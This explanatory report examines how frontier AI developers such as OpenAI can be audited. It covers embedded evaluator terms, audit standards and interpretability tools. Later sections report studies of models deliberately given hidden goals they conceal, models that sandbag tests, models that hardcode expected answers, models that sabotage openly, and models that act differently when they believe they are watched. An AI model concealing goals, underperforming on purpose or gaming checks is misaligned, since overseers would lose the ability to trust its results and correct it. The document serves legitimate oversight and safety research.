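| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and (by preliminary agreement) its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the chosen run and agreed access |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether trained models behave as intended | Sees models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
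| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but also publishes findings |

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its answers or actions. Examining the largest run makes sense, much as financial auditors look at the largest items in the accounts. But this is narrower than what METR had proposed in October, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote.

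Goodfire's role is the furthest from an audit. Its job is mostly to help OpenAI improve its models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares this to contract work but still welcomes it because OpenAI could use the help.

Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. It will examine four claims by OpenAI:

1. Training did not reward models for subversion, meaning attempts to undermine the company's control over them.
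2. Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommended the method of confirming or refuting a developer's claims, partly because independent auditors in other industries work that way. The method's weakness is that nobody checks anything the developer makes no claim about.

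The third claim would be especially hard to confirm. A single clear case of subversion would refute it. But if Apollo read 3,000 random sessions out of a million and found no attempts, the rest could still contain almost 1,000. Apollo would have to use automated searches and look most closely at the sessions where subversion would benefit a model most.

To check these claims, Apollo can see relevant code and data, read the models' reasoning and rewards from reinforcement learning, and question versions of a model saved partway through training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that this access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad.

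### Apollo's terms beside those of a financial audit

| | Financial audit | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to employees | The auditor may question anyone who could have relevant evidence | OpenAI chooses who may discuss confidential matters, and Apollo can suggest names |
| Written statements from the company | Managers sign a representation letter, which cannot replace other evidence | Apollo needs a formal attestation from OpenAI, or its own proof, to publish what it learned from employees |
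| Evidence behind the findings | Mostly stays in the auditor's files | Apollo explains its methods and findings, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence |
| Missing evidence | The auditor qualifies the opinion or declines to give one | Apollo says which questions it could not assess |

Redactions are the least unusual of these terms. Readers of a company's accounts accept the auditor's opinion without seeing the bank letters and invoices that the auditor checked. They have some reason to accept it, because an inspector can later review the auditor's files. Brundage and colleagues want a similar inspector for AI auditors. Without one, readers who cannot see Apollo's evidence can rely only on Apollo's own assurance that it was good enough.

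OpenAI's *attestations* serve a different purpose from the management representations that financial auditors collect, although in both cases the company formally vouches for a statement. Financial auditors use representations to add the managers' word to evidence they already have, while Apollo may tell the public something it has heard only if OpenAI attests to it.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a safety test. If the test records confirm it, Apollo can publish the finding. If there are no records, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI attests that the engineer is right. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but cannot repeat what the engineer said. Arruñada would call her information observable but not verifiable.

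The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be mistaken and Apollo might misunderstand a casual remark. It also gives OpenAI a reason to confirm true statements, because a refusal looks suspicious. But OpenAI might also refuse for an innocent reason, such as protecting a trade secret, so readers cannot tell how much a refusal should concern them.

The limits on interviews are harder to defend. An employee who knows about a problem may be the only person who can tell an outsider where to look. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee. Someone who is afraid of their manager will probably not make contact. OpenAI says assessors may ask to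 speak to people who are not on the approved list.

### What assessors can say when they don't get the evidence

Unlike financial auditors, AI assessors have no standard wording for missing evidence, so what they can say depends on their contracts.

Among Anthropic's outside auditors, METR has the most freedom to report. It can publish its conclusions without approval, describe the limits on its access and dispute redactions. SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish, and in principle this applies even to complaints about what it could not see. Accenture's publication rights are also more limited than METR's.

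At OpenAI, Apollo plans two reports, one on training and one on the other three claims. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. Apollo can list the questions it couldn't answer and say how each redaction affects a reader's ability to judge the findings. OpenAI says all its assessors may publish findings after it redacts confidential information. That promise doesn't settle whether METR, Transluce and Goodfire can describe refusals in as much detail as Apollo can.

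These rights matter because if an assessor can publish only positive findings, readers cannot tell a company with no problems from one that hid them. If the assessor can also report that it asked for records and did not get them, the company faces some consequence for refusing. How serious that consequence is depends on who reads the report and whether they can act on it.

### The dispute over OpenAI's promise

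Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Critics say the November agreements fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's Slack messages, where they could see what employees tell each other about a problem.

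Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators during the Hugging Face investigation, before the company fired him and two other safety employees. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mowshowitz also thinks OpenAI has not kept the promise, but he is glad that capable assessors are doing useful work that nobody forced OpenAI to allow. Transluce, one of the four, said at the start that its assessment was not comparable to employee-level access.

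OpenAI replied that this is only the first phase. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are checking. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what it may share. The list includes source code, training data and monitoring systems, which is more than all but a few outsiders had seen of a frontier developer before.

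The critics are right about the promise. An employee does not need permission to talk to most colleagues, and OpenAI's reply doesn't claim that its assessors have the same freedom. But limited access can still be enough to support a specific claim. With complete records of one training run, Apollo could say a good deal about what that run rewarded, though very little about whether other models had attempted subversion inside the company.

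Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that by early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had accused OpenAI of reducing the audit's scope to one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented what was only the initial access. Chen said the assessors have access to OpenAI's largest training run, its transcripts and its monitors, and are in contact with staff, and that Apollo can ask for more. He also objected to Meinke trying to influence the decision in public while the two sides were still talking.

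Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because neither side has named a particular request that OpenAI refused. Nightingale's researchers think Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. In a financial audit, that would be a disclaimer of opinion, which makes many lenders hesitate. OpenAI has not made any decision about training or releasing its models conditional on Apollo's findings.

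## What an AI developer can be audited against

Even an auditor with full access needs a specific standard to judge a developer against. Suppose the auditor finds that a developer's misuse filter blocks 97 per cent of dangerous requests. The developer passes if it promised 95 per cent and fails if it promised 99. If it promised only "robust" safeguards, the auditor has no basis for deciding whether it passes.

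The rule has to exist before the audit starts. An auditor who chooses it afterwards can set it just below 97 per cent to please a client, and readers cannot compare two developers whose auditors chose different rules. The auditor can still keep the exact tests secret, much as financial auditors apply published standards without telling the client which invoices they will examine. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming and to define measures themselves, not only use those the company picked. But Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit.

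### How far the comparison with accounts goes

An auditor could treat a developer's system card like a financial statement, its safeguards like internal controls and its safety framework like an accounting policy.

The comparison works best for safeguards. A company may require two people to approve each payment, and a developer may require two people to approve each copy of its model weights. An auditor can test either rule by asking for the records of 60 approvals. Misuse filters are harder to test this way because attackers keep looking for ways around them. Once an attacker publishes a working trick, thousands of others can use it the next day, so a filter that worked in every sampled case last month may fail this month.

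A system card is like a financial statement in that managers write it for outsiders and are responsible for it. But a company's accounts must cover everything it owns and owes, under headings that accounting standards define, while a developer largely decides what goes into a system card. An auditor could confirm every number in the card without learning of a bad result that the developer left out. Such an omission is harder to detect than a loan missing from a company's accounts, because the borrowed cash would still need an explanation, whereas leaving out a failed test doesn't change the rest of the card.

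A safety framework is more like a set of loan conditions written by the borrower than like an accounting policy. An accounting policy is a choice between methods that the standards allow. A shop that bought identical lamps at £10 and later at £12 may assume that it sold the older ones first, or value them all at the average price, but it may not value them at £20. If it switches methods, it must tell readers and normally recalculate the previous year's figures. A developer faces few such limits on what it writes in its framework or when it makes changes. An auditor could still apply the accountants' rule on changes by reporting whether the first model released under a new framework would also have passed under the old one.

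### A promise and a claim

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI promises that it "will work with third parties to evaluate safeguards" through *stress testing*, in which outsiders try to break a model's safeguards. The promise applies only when OpenAI itself decides that a release "warrants" such testing and can find testing of "high quality". OpenAI adds that it "may seek this out in particular" for models above its High capability threshold.

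To check this, an auditor would ask who decided whether each release needed stress testing, when and why they did so, and which testers OpenAI considered. The auditor would then ask the testers directly what they had done, as a financial auditor writes to a bank to confirm a client's balance.

Most of the important words in OpenAI's promise have no agreed measure. Nobody has defined when a release "warrants" testing or what makes testing "high quality", and "work with" could mean anything from a phone call to a month of attacks on the model. OpenAI also judges whether the conditions apply, so it could skip outside testing for every model without breaking its promise. Stelling and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scored OpenAI's framework at 25 per cent on having third parties replicate its evaluations.

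OpenAI could still misstate its compliance. Suppose its staff concluded that a model needed stress testing and a good tester was available, but the company released the model without the test and reported that it had followed its framework. That would be a material misstatement, since a customer would wrongly assume that nobody at OpenAI had seen a need for the test.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) recommends replacing optional clauses with "if-then" commitments. One of its examples of an optional clause is Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions. An auditor could do much more with a commitment like this invented one: "Before we release any model above the High threshold, two outside teams will attack its final safeguards for ten working days."

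A claim in OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 is harder to check. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", but that it was applying the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

An auditor would want all the relevant test results, including any that OpenAI left out of its system card, and proof that the version tested was the one released. The auditor should also ask whether any of the company's biologists disagreed. The best evidence would probably be a trial in which novices attempt laboratory tasks with and without the model.

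OpenAI's framework helps by defining a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, but it does not quantify "meaningfully". If 10 per cent of novices completed a task without the model and 16 per cent completed it with the model, experts could disagree about whether the difference was meaningful. With 50 people in each group, it would be only five successes against eight, which could easily be luck. "Definitive" is an even bigger problem, because a company that had never run a trial could truthfully say that it had no definitive evidence. The auditor therefore has to judge how hard the company looked for evidence.

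The claim would be materially misleading if OpenAI had left out a trial in which the model clearly helped novices. Correcting the claim would not have changed the safeguards, since OpenAI was already applying the stronger ones, but the correction would have mattered to a government trying to judge how dangerous such models had become.

### When an error is material

The accountants' rule of thumb that an error matters if it exceeds 5 per cent of profit does not carry over to safety claims. If a developer reports that its filter blocks 99 per cent of dangerous requests and the true figure is 98, the error is only one point, but 20,000 of every million dangerous requests get through instead of 10,000. Few readers would care about a two-point error on a biology test, where the model scored 62 per cent and the developer reported 60, unless the developer's danger threshold was 61.

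An auditor could call an error material if correcting it would change whether a model is released or which safeguards it needs, or would raise the expected number of failures by, say, half. The auditor should publish this rule with the opinion, because an insurer and a customer may care about different errors.

Errors in safety claims also don't cancel out the way accounting errors can. A company that overstates one sale by £1 million and understates another by the same amount still reports the right profit. But if one filter lets through questions about nerve gas, another that blocks harmless questions about baking doesn't make up for it.

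### Three kinds of audit

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether its models can help people make biological weapons, and it runs those tests carefully. The framework doesn't mention cyberattacks, although the developer's latest model is very good at them. The developer would pass an audit against its own framework, but it would fail one against an outside standard that also requires cyberattack tests. An auditor who had to say whether the risk was acceptable would need to estimate how much damage the model could do.

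| What the auditor judges against | What a pass tells the reader | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own framework | The company kept its promises | Whether the promises were good enough |
| An outside standard | The company meets requirements it did not write | Whether those requirements make its models safe |
| Acceptable risk | The auditor thinks the danger is low enough | Whether another auditor would agree |

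**The developer's own framework.** An auditor can check whether a company follows its own framework. Homewood and colleagues call this a *compliance review*, and distinguish it from an *adequacy review*, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough. In a compliance review, the reviewer can grade each promise as the company wrote it, which takes little work but leaves vague wording unresolved. Alternatively, the company can first turn each promise into a list of controls, and the reviewer then checks a random selection of them. In one of their examples, the company promises to keep its *safety case* (the written argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after the model's release. The controls include naming two employees to monitor it, reviewing threats every quarter and meeting after each release.

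Some promises are easier to grade by how well established a process is. Homewood and colleagues describe a scale from 1 to 5 for a promise to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities. A company gets a 1 if it barely forecasts, a 3 if it forecasts consistently and managers use the results, and a 5 if its forecasts are consistently as accurate as those of the best forecasters.

The evidence can range from organisation charts to system logs and the reviewer's own tests. Charts are easy to check but mostly show what the company intends to do. Since accounting firms know how to review compliance and firms like METR know AI, Homewood and colleagues suggest they could work together.

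The main weakness of compliance reviews is that a company can make them easier to pass by promising less. Stelling and colleagues gave most frameworks low scores, so a developer could keep every promise in its framework even if the framework was poor. The company or a firm it hires would also choose the controls, and could choose easy ones. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns more generally that evaluations on developers' terms reinforce a narrow, developer-centred purpose. Still, a compliance review would show whether a developer keeps its promises. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that existing assurance covered this.

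One outside standard is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on severe risks requires signatories to write a framework, assess certain risks and report serious incidents. Gomez and colleagues explain that signatories must also make somebody responsible for telling the board whether risk management is adequate. But each developer defines and justifies the level of risk it will accept, so an auditor still has to start from the company's own rule on the most important question, how much risk is acceptable.

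ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. Auditors check whether the organisation has a policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems. The standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so a certificate shows that a developer has an orderly process for managing risk, but not how much risk remains. According to Homewood and colleagues, the specialist firms that audit against the standard have experience mostly with companies that use AI, and less with the developers of the underlying models.

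AEF-1 is a standard for evaluators' working conditions, so meeting it does not directly show whether a developer is safe. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, and its checklist includes whether the developer controls the evaluator. In its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the group names METR, Transluce and SecureBio as early adopters but says far more work is necessary.

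*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) shows how much a checklist's disclosures depend on its wording. One question in AEF-1 is whether any evaluator works for the developer at the same time. In a November assessment of Anthropic, METR answered "No", although one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. The answer was correct because discussing a job is not employment. METR apparently disclosed the talks too, since Bak-Coleman links to its disclosures, but someone who read only the checklist answer would not have learned of them.

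**Acceptable risk.** The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would require both compliance audits and audits of whether risk is acceptable. According to the political newsletter amuse on X (*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*), large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. The largest would also need a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether following the framework keeps catastrophic risk acceptable. Fathom (2026), which promotes IVOs, describes the bill's single standard as "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk".

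Most readers want a direct judgement of risk, but that is the hardest kind of judgement to support. One IVO might accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year and another only 1 in 100,000, and both could call their limit "adequate". There are too few past disasters to show which estimates are right. Tests are a limited substitute. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether results mean much outside the test settings (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Before looking at the evidence, an IVO could at least state the level of risk it would accept.

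### Model, product or company

Financial auditors know what to include because accounting standards require a company's group accounts to cover every business it controls, but AI auditors have no equivalent rule. A model may refuse a dangerous request in a chat window but carry it out in a product that connects it to a web browser. Testing the model in both settings would still not show whether an employee could steal its weights.

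Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model, the systems around it, and the company's governance, such as who can stop a release. They think model audits give the strongest direct evidence about dangerous abilities but don't protect against theft. Brundage and colleagues use the term *abstraction error* for judging a company's overall risk from only part of it.

A wider audit is more relevant but less exact. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that moving from a model to a system to several interacting AI agents adds many sources of variation to the results. An auditor can measure how often one version of a model refuses a fixed set of requests, but needs many separate pieces of evidence to support the broader claim that a company "manages misuse well." The auditor should therefore state in the opinion exactly what they examined.

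### How long a finding lasts

An auditor's opinion on last year's profit still holds if the company changes its products this year. But people read a safety audit to learn about the system they are using today, and Brundage and colleagues warn that its conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three more could come out within a year of an audit.

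Gomez and colleagues expect audit findings about models to go out of date fastest, because attackers find new tricks and developers change the models. Controls such as access limits change more slowly, and governance changes slowest. An auditor might therefore examine a company's governance once a year but test its filters every day.

This is why Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically once their stated conditions fail. An opinion on a filter might hold only while the company uses the same model, filter settings and list of connected tools. To check the model, the auditor could record its *hash*, a short code calculated from the model's file. Any change to the file would change the hash, but the hash wouldn't show whether the change mattered.

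Repeated tests can help to show whether an audit's findings still hold after an update. Suppose a filter missed 1 per cent of dangerous requests during the audit and an update raises this to 3 per cent. If the auditor's software sends 1,000 such requests a day and raises an alarm at 20 misses, it has about a 98 per cent chance of detecting the change on the first day. If the miss rate stayed at 1 per cent, the software would raise about one false alarm a year.

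The requests need to vary, or the developer could train the filter to block only those requests. They should also look like ordinary use. Krywko describes research by Transluce in which models behaved differently depending on who they believed they were talking to. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't think they are looking. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce replied that random samples do not reveal new problems before they happen.

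Internal auditors could monitor a developer between outside audits. Most large listed companies have internal auditors, who check the company's controls and report to its board. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a team that combines a head employed by the developer with outside specialists, because the developer could then limit who sees its most sensitive information. Such a team could learn of a planned change before it happened. But the developer would pay the team, so an outside auditor should retest some of its work, as financial auditors do before they rely on internal audit.

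### Standards first or audits first

Some people want agreed rules before audits begin. In *The 1970 Law That Solves AI's Legitimacy Crisis*, Andrews (2026), an accountant whose profession depends on official definitions, uses the American Fair Credit Reporting Act as his model. Before 1970, credit bureaus, courts and lawmakers used different words for the same things. Congress defined the terms, made the bureaus follow consistent procedures and let people challenge mistakes in their files. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposes a body that would regularly update standards for testing general-purpose AI and approve outside evaluators.

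Others fear that early rules would lock in the wrong methods. Fathom wants licensed verifiers to compete and improve their methods. NIST, the American standards agency, planned to leave detailed methods out of its draft standard for testing AI because the field was changing fast. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asked the agency to add guidance on practices that have emerged for advanced models. The forum represents AI developers, so that guidance would draw heavily on the practices of the companies under audit.

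The history of accounting mostly supports starting audits before the rules are complete. Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 required companies to have auditors and a "full and fair" balance sheet, but didn't define "full and fair". In the United States, most public companies already had audits by 1933, but the accounting profession didn't begin issuing a regular series of accounting rules until 1939. That year it also told auditors to inspect goods in warehouses and to write to customers about their debts. Auditors of the drug company McKesson & Robbins had not routinely done either, and had failed to notice that about $19 million of its reported assets didn't exist.

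This history is only partly reassuring for AI, because the profession did not tighten its audit rules until after a large fraud. Early auditors also had centuries of bookkeeping to build on, and knew what a sale or a debt was. And rules sometimes came before practice, as in 1907, when federal regulators began telling American railroads how to keep their accounts.

AI auditors could begin with claims that already have a clear meaning, such as how many people can copy the weights or whether a test took place before a release. Claims about "meaningful" help with weapons need an agreed definition first. Auditors also need to publish their criteria, because nobody can build a standard from secret ones. Some evaluators have started to share methods. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, completed its first guidance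 for outside evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). But people at a meeting of the network were still asking how flexible a report template should be, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

### Records made at the time

Auditors need records made at the time of each decision, whether or not there is an agreed standard. Under the 1970 law, credit bureaus had to trace disputed items to their sources, and Andrews complains that much workplace AI has no such audit trail. A developer's record of a release should show who approved it, which test results they had seen, what rule they applied and who objected. If staff write the record after an accident, they may remember being more careful than they were. The developer could prove when it wrote a record by sending the auditor the record's hash the same day, without revealing the contents.

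Companies have reasons to avoid keeping such records. According to Homewood and colleagues, proof that a company knew of a danger and did too little could help establish negligence in court. Employees who expect reviewers to read their messages may also move sensitive discussions elsewhere. A good rule would therefore require records for a short list of important decisions, such as releasing a model or switching off a safeguard, and treat a missing record as a failure. If developers start keeping these records now, auditors will be able to apply later standards to today's decisions.

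## Model internals as audit evidence

A developer's records show what its staff did. An auditor with white-box access can also examine the model itself, which might reveal things that behavioural tests miss, such as an unintended goal. But nobody can read a model's weights the way an accountant reads a set of books.

### Why weights are unlike a ledger

A single weight in a model has no fixed meaning, unlike a ledger entry for £500 owed by a customer, which means the same thing whatever the other entries are. If a small part of a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, weights of 3 and 4 give the same output as weights of 6 and 2, because both pairs multiply any input by 12. An auditor therefore cannot call a weight of 3 right or wrong on its own. Real models have billions of weights, and a single one can affect answers on many unrelated subjects.

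Models can also behave alike but work differently inside. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, compared two small models that had learned the same quirk about baking cakes through different training methods. Both showed the quirk about 71 per cent of the time. The researchers used the *logit lens*, a simple tool that converts a model's intermediate computations into the words they make most likely. Words related to the quirk turned up more often in one model than in the other. An auditor who knows what a fault looks like inside one model therefore can't assume that it will look the same in another.

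A financial auditor can check a debt against the customer's own records, but no outsider keeps a record of what a model's activations represent. Auditors of AI models have to check what they see inside a model against other evidence about the same model, such as its behaviour or training data.

### What interpretability tools recover

Most interpretability tools work on a model's activations instead of its weights. A model processes text in short pieces called tokens. For each token, each of the model's layers (its successive stages of computation) produces a list of thousands of numbers, which are the activations.

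A *probe* turns this list into a score for one property. To build a probe for deception, researchers collect activations while a model gives honest and dishonest answers. They then choose the numbers w₁ to wₙ in the formula

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

so that dishonest answers score higher, where h₁ to hₙ are the activations. A probe is cheap to run, but it answers only the question that its builders thought to ask.

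A *sparse autoencoder* breaks the list down into a few *features* from a large learned dictionary. Researchers work out what each feature means by looking at the texts that activate it most. This can reveal things nobody asked about, although the dictionary may be incomplete.

Newer tools, which can be called activation readers, produce sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns an activation into a short description in English. The second gets only the description and tries to rebuild the activation from it. Training rewards the pair for making this error small:

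error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original list of numbers and ĥ is the rebuilt one. The finished readers recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations, so even a good description leaves out at least a fifth of that variation.

The training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activation, even if some details are false. Given an activation from a text about Korean historical records, one reader got the subject right but named a chronicle that does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to general themes than to details, and more weight to claims that recur over several tokens.

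### How researchers check a reading

One way to check a reading is to change what it describes and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the readings already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the reading to fit "mouse", rebuilt the activation from the edited text and fed the difference into the model. About half the time this changed the rhyme, usually to "mouse" or "house", so the reading had evidently picked up something the model was using.

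Another check is to look for a cause outside the model, much as an auditor traces a strange ledger entry back to a faulty invoice. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the readings mentioned Russian well before the answer began. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They used the readings to decide where to look in the training data, and the examples they found there proved the suspicion correct.

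In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested readers on tasks that resemble parts of an audit. In one, a small model invented a result after a tool failed, and the readings sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records". In another, the question was whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Longer training and better designs did not improve the readers' scores on this second task, perhaps because activations contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. This is a serious gap, since auditors often need that information.

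Bazzani and Mossing also tried penalising false claims. Penalties throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges, rather like the work of the defensive auditors Arruñada describes. A short period of penalties at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate without this problem.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), a draft paper by a single author, suggests that readings are still weak on details. A true description fitted an activation better than descriptions of other conversations did in all 320 comparisons. But when the rival description differed from the true one in a single claim, the true one fitted better only 60.2 per cent of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is not clearly better than chance. So if a reading suggests that a model is hiding a failed test, it is more trustworthy as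 evidence that a test is involved than as evidence that the model is hiding the failure.

### A search for a planted goal

These checks mostly start from behaviour that somebody has already noticed. To test whether auditors can discover a goal without such a clue, researchers plant a goal in a model and ask other people to find it. Marks and colleagues proposed this kind of test, called an *auditing game*, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025).

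Their model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim of pleasing its *reward model*, the system that scores answers during training. The researchers first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as scoring recipes higher if they included chocolate, but others were dangerous, such as scoring answers lower if they advised seeing a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Auditors had to identify the hidden aim, so noticing the chocolate in recipes was not enough.

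*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of researchers searched the model without knowing what the goal was, and three found it. This is the most encouraging result so far for human auditors, but four teams are a small sample, and participants in such an exercise know there is something to find.

People can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent, introduced in July 2025, that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the goal 13 per cent of the time and often fixated on its first idea. When Anthropic ran many agents at once and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Both figures may be too high, since Anthropic had used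 the same game while developing the agent.

Data search and interpretability were both key to winning, but they were less separate than they seem. Sparse autoencoders helped only when their training included the documents that planted the goal, so they may have worked mainly as a way to search those documents. An outside auditor might not have the documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game in 2026 with tools trained only on ordinary text. Agents with an activation reader could find the hidden goal without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Typically, an agent would notice chocolate in a recipe, read the activations and find descriptions that mentioned known biases of reward models. The activation reader had an advantage because it began as a copy of the model with the hidden goal, but an auditor could also build one from a copy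 of the real model being audited.

### Success by type of access

AuditBench covers many more planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery or a quiet preference for Russia's interests. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each one and then made ten guesses at its behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

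| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper AI writing many prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's next message, with a helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

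Other white-box tools did better than the one in the table, but none matched the best black-box tools. Their value depended on how the model had learned its behaviour. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average for the easiest targets, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour and had weaker training against confessing. They lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points for models with stronger training against confessing.

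More evidence can make an audit worse if the investigator uses it badly. The honesty tool made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder found features related to programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A human expert or a stronger agent might have followed the clue, so these figures probably understate the value of white-box access.

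An ordinary customer could not use all of the best tools, even though they count as black-box. Chat products don't usually let people choose the first words of an answer or make the model write the user's side of the conversation. An auditor would have to negotiate for these options, though a developer could grant them much more easily than access to the weights.

### False alarms

All 56 models in AuditBench had something for an auditor to find, so the benchmark cannot show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model with nothing to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a game run by Britain's AISI and FAR.AI, a research organisation. One team prepared five models, two of which *sandbagged*, meaning they did worse on certain tests than they could have. A second team of three or four people had to identify which ones were sandbagging.

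After 160 person-hours with test transcripts, prompts and probes, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They accused all three innocent models and missed one of the two guilty ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, they got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

The other team had given the innocent models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors, and these habits set off the probes. The probes also correctly detected deception in one guilty model, but the auditors had no good way to tell which signals to trust.

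Retraining was more useful for undoing sandbagging than for detecting it. Training on a single correct example from a test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models on that test. It sometimes raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. But an auditor who mainly wants to know how dangerous a model could be can report the higher score without deciding whether the model had been sandbagging.

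Auditors do better when a model does not try to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's own methods on models trained to sabotage the company openly. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and accused neither of the two innocent models. But with only two innocent models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 78 per cent.

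### Planted goals and natural ones

The detection rate in these games might be higher or lower than the rate for goals that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that brief extra training changes a small part of a model in ways that tools can detect. A goal that developed over the whole of training might be more spread out and harder to find.

But planted goals may also be harder to find than goals a model develops on its own. Researchers trained the sandbagging models directly to perform poorly, so the models never had to reason about it in writing. A model that developed sandbagging without such training might show signs of it in its written reasoning.

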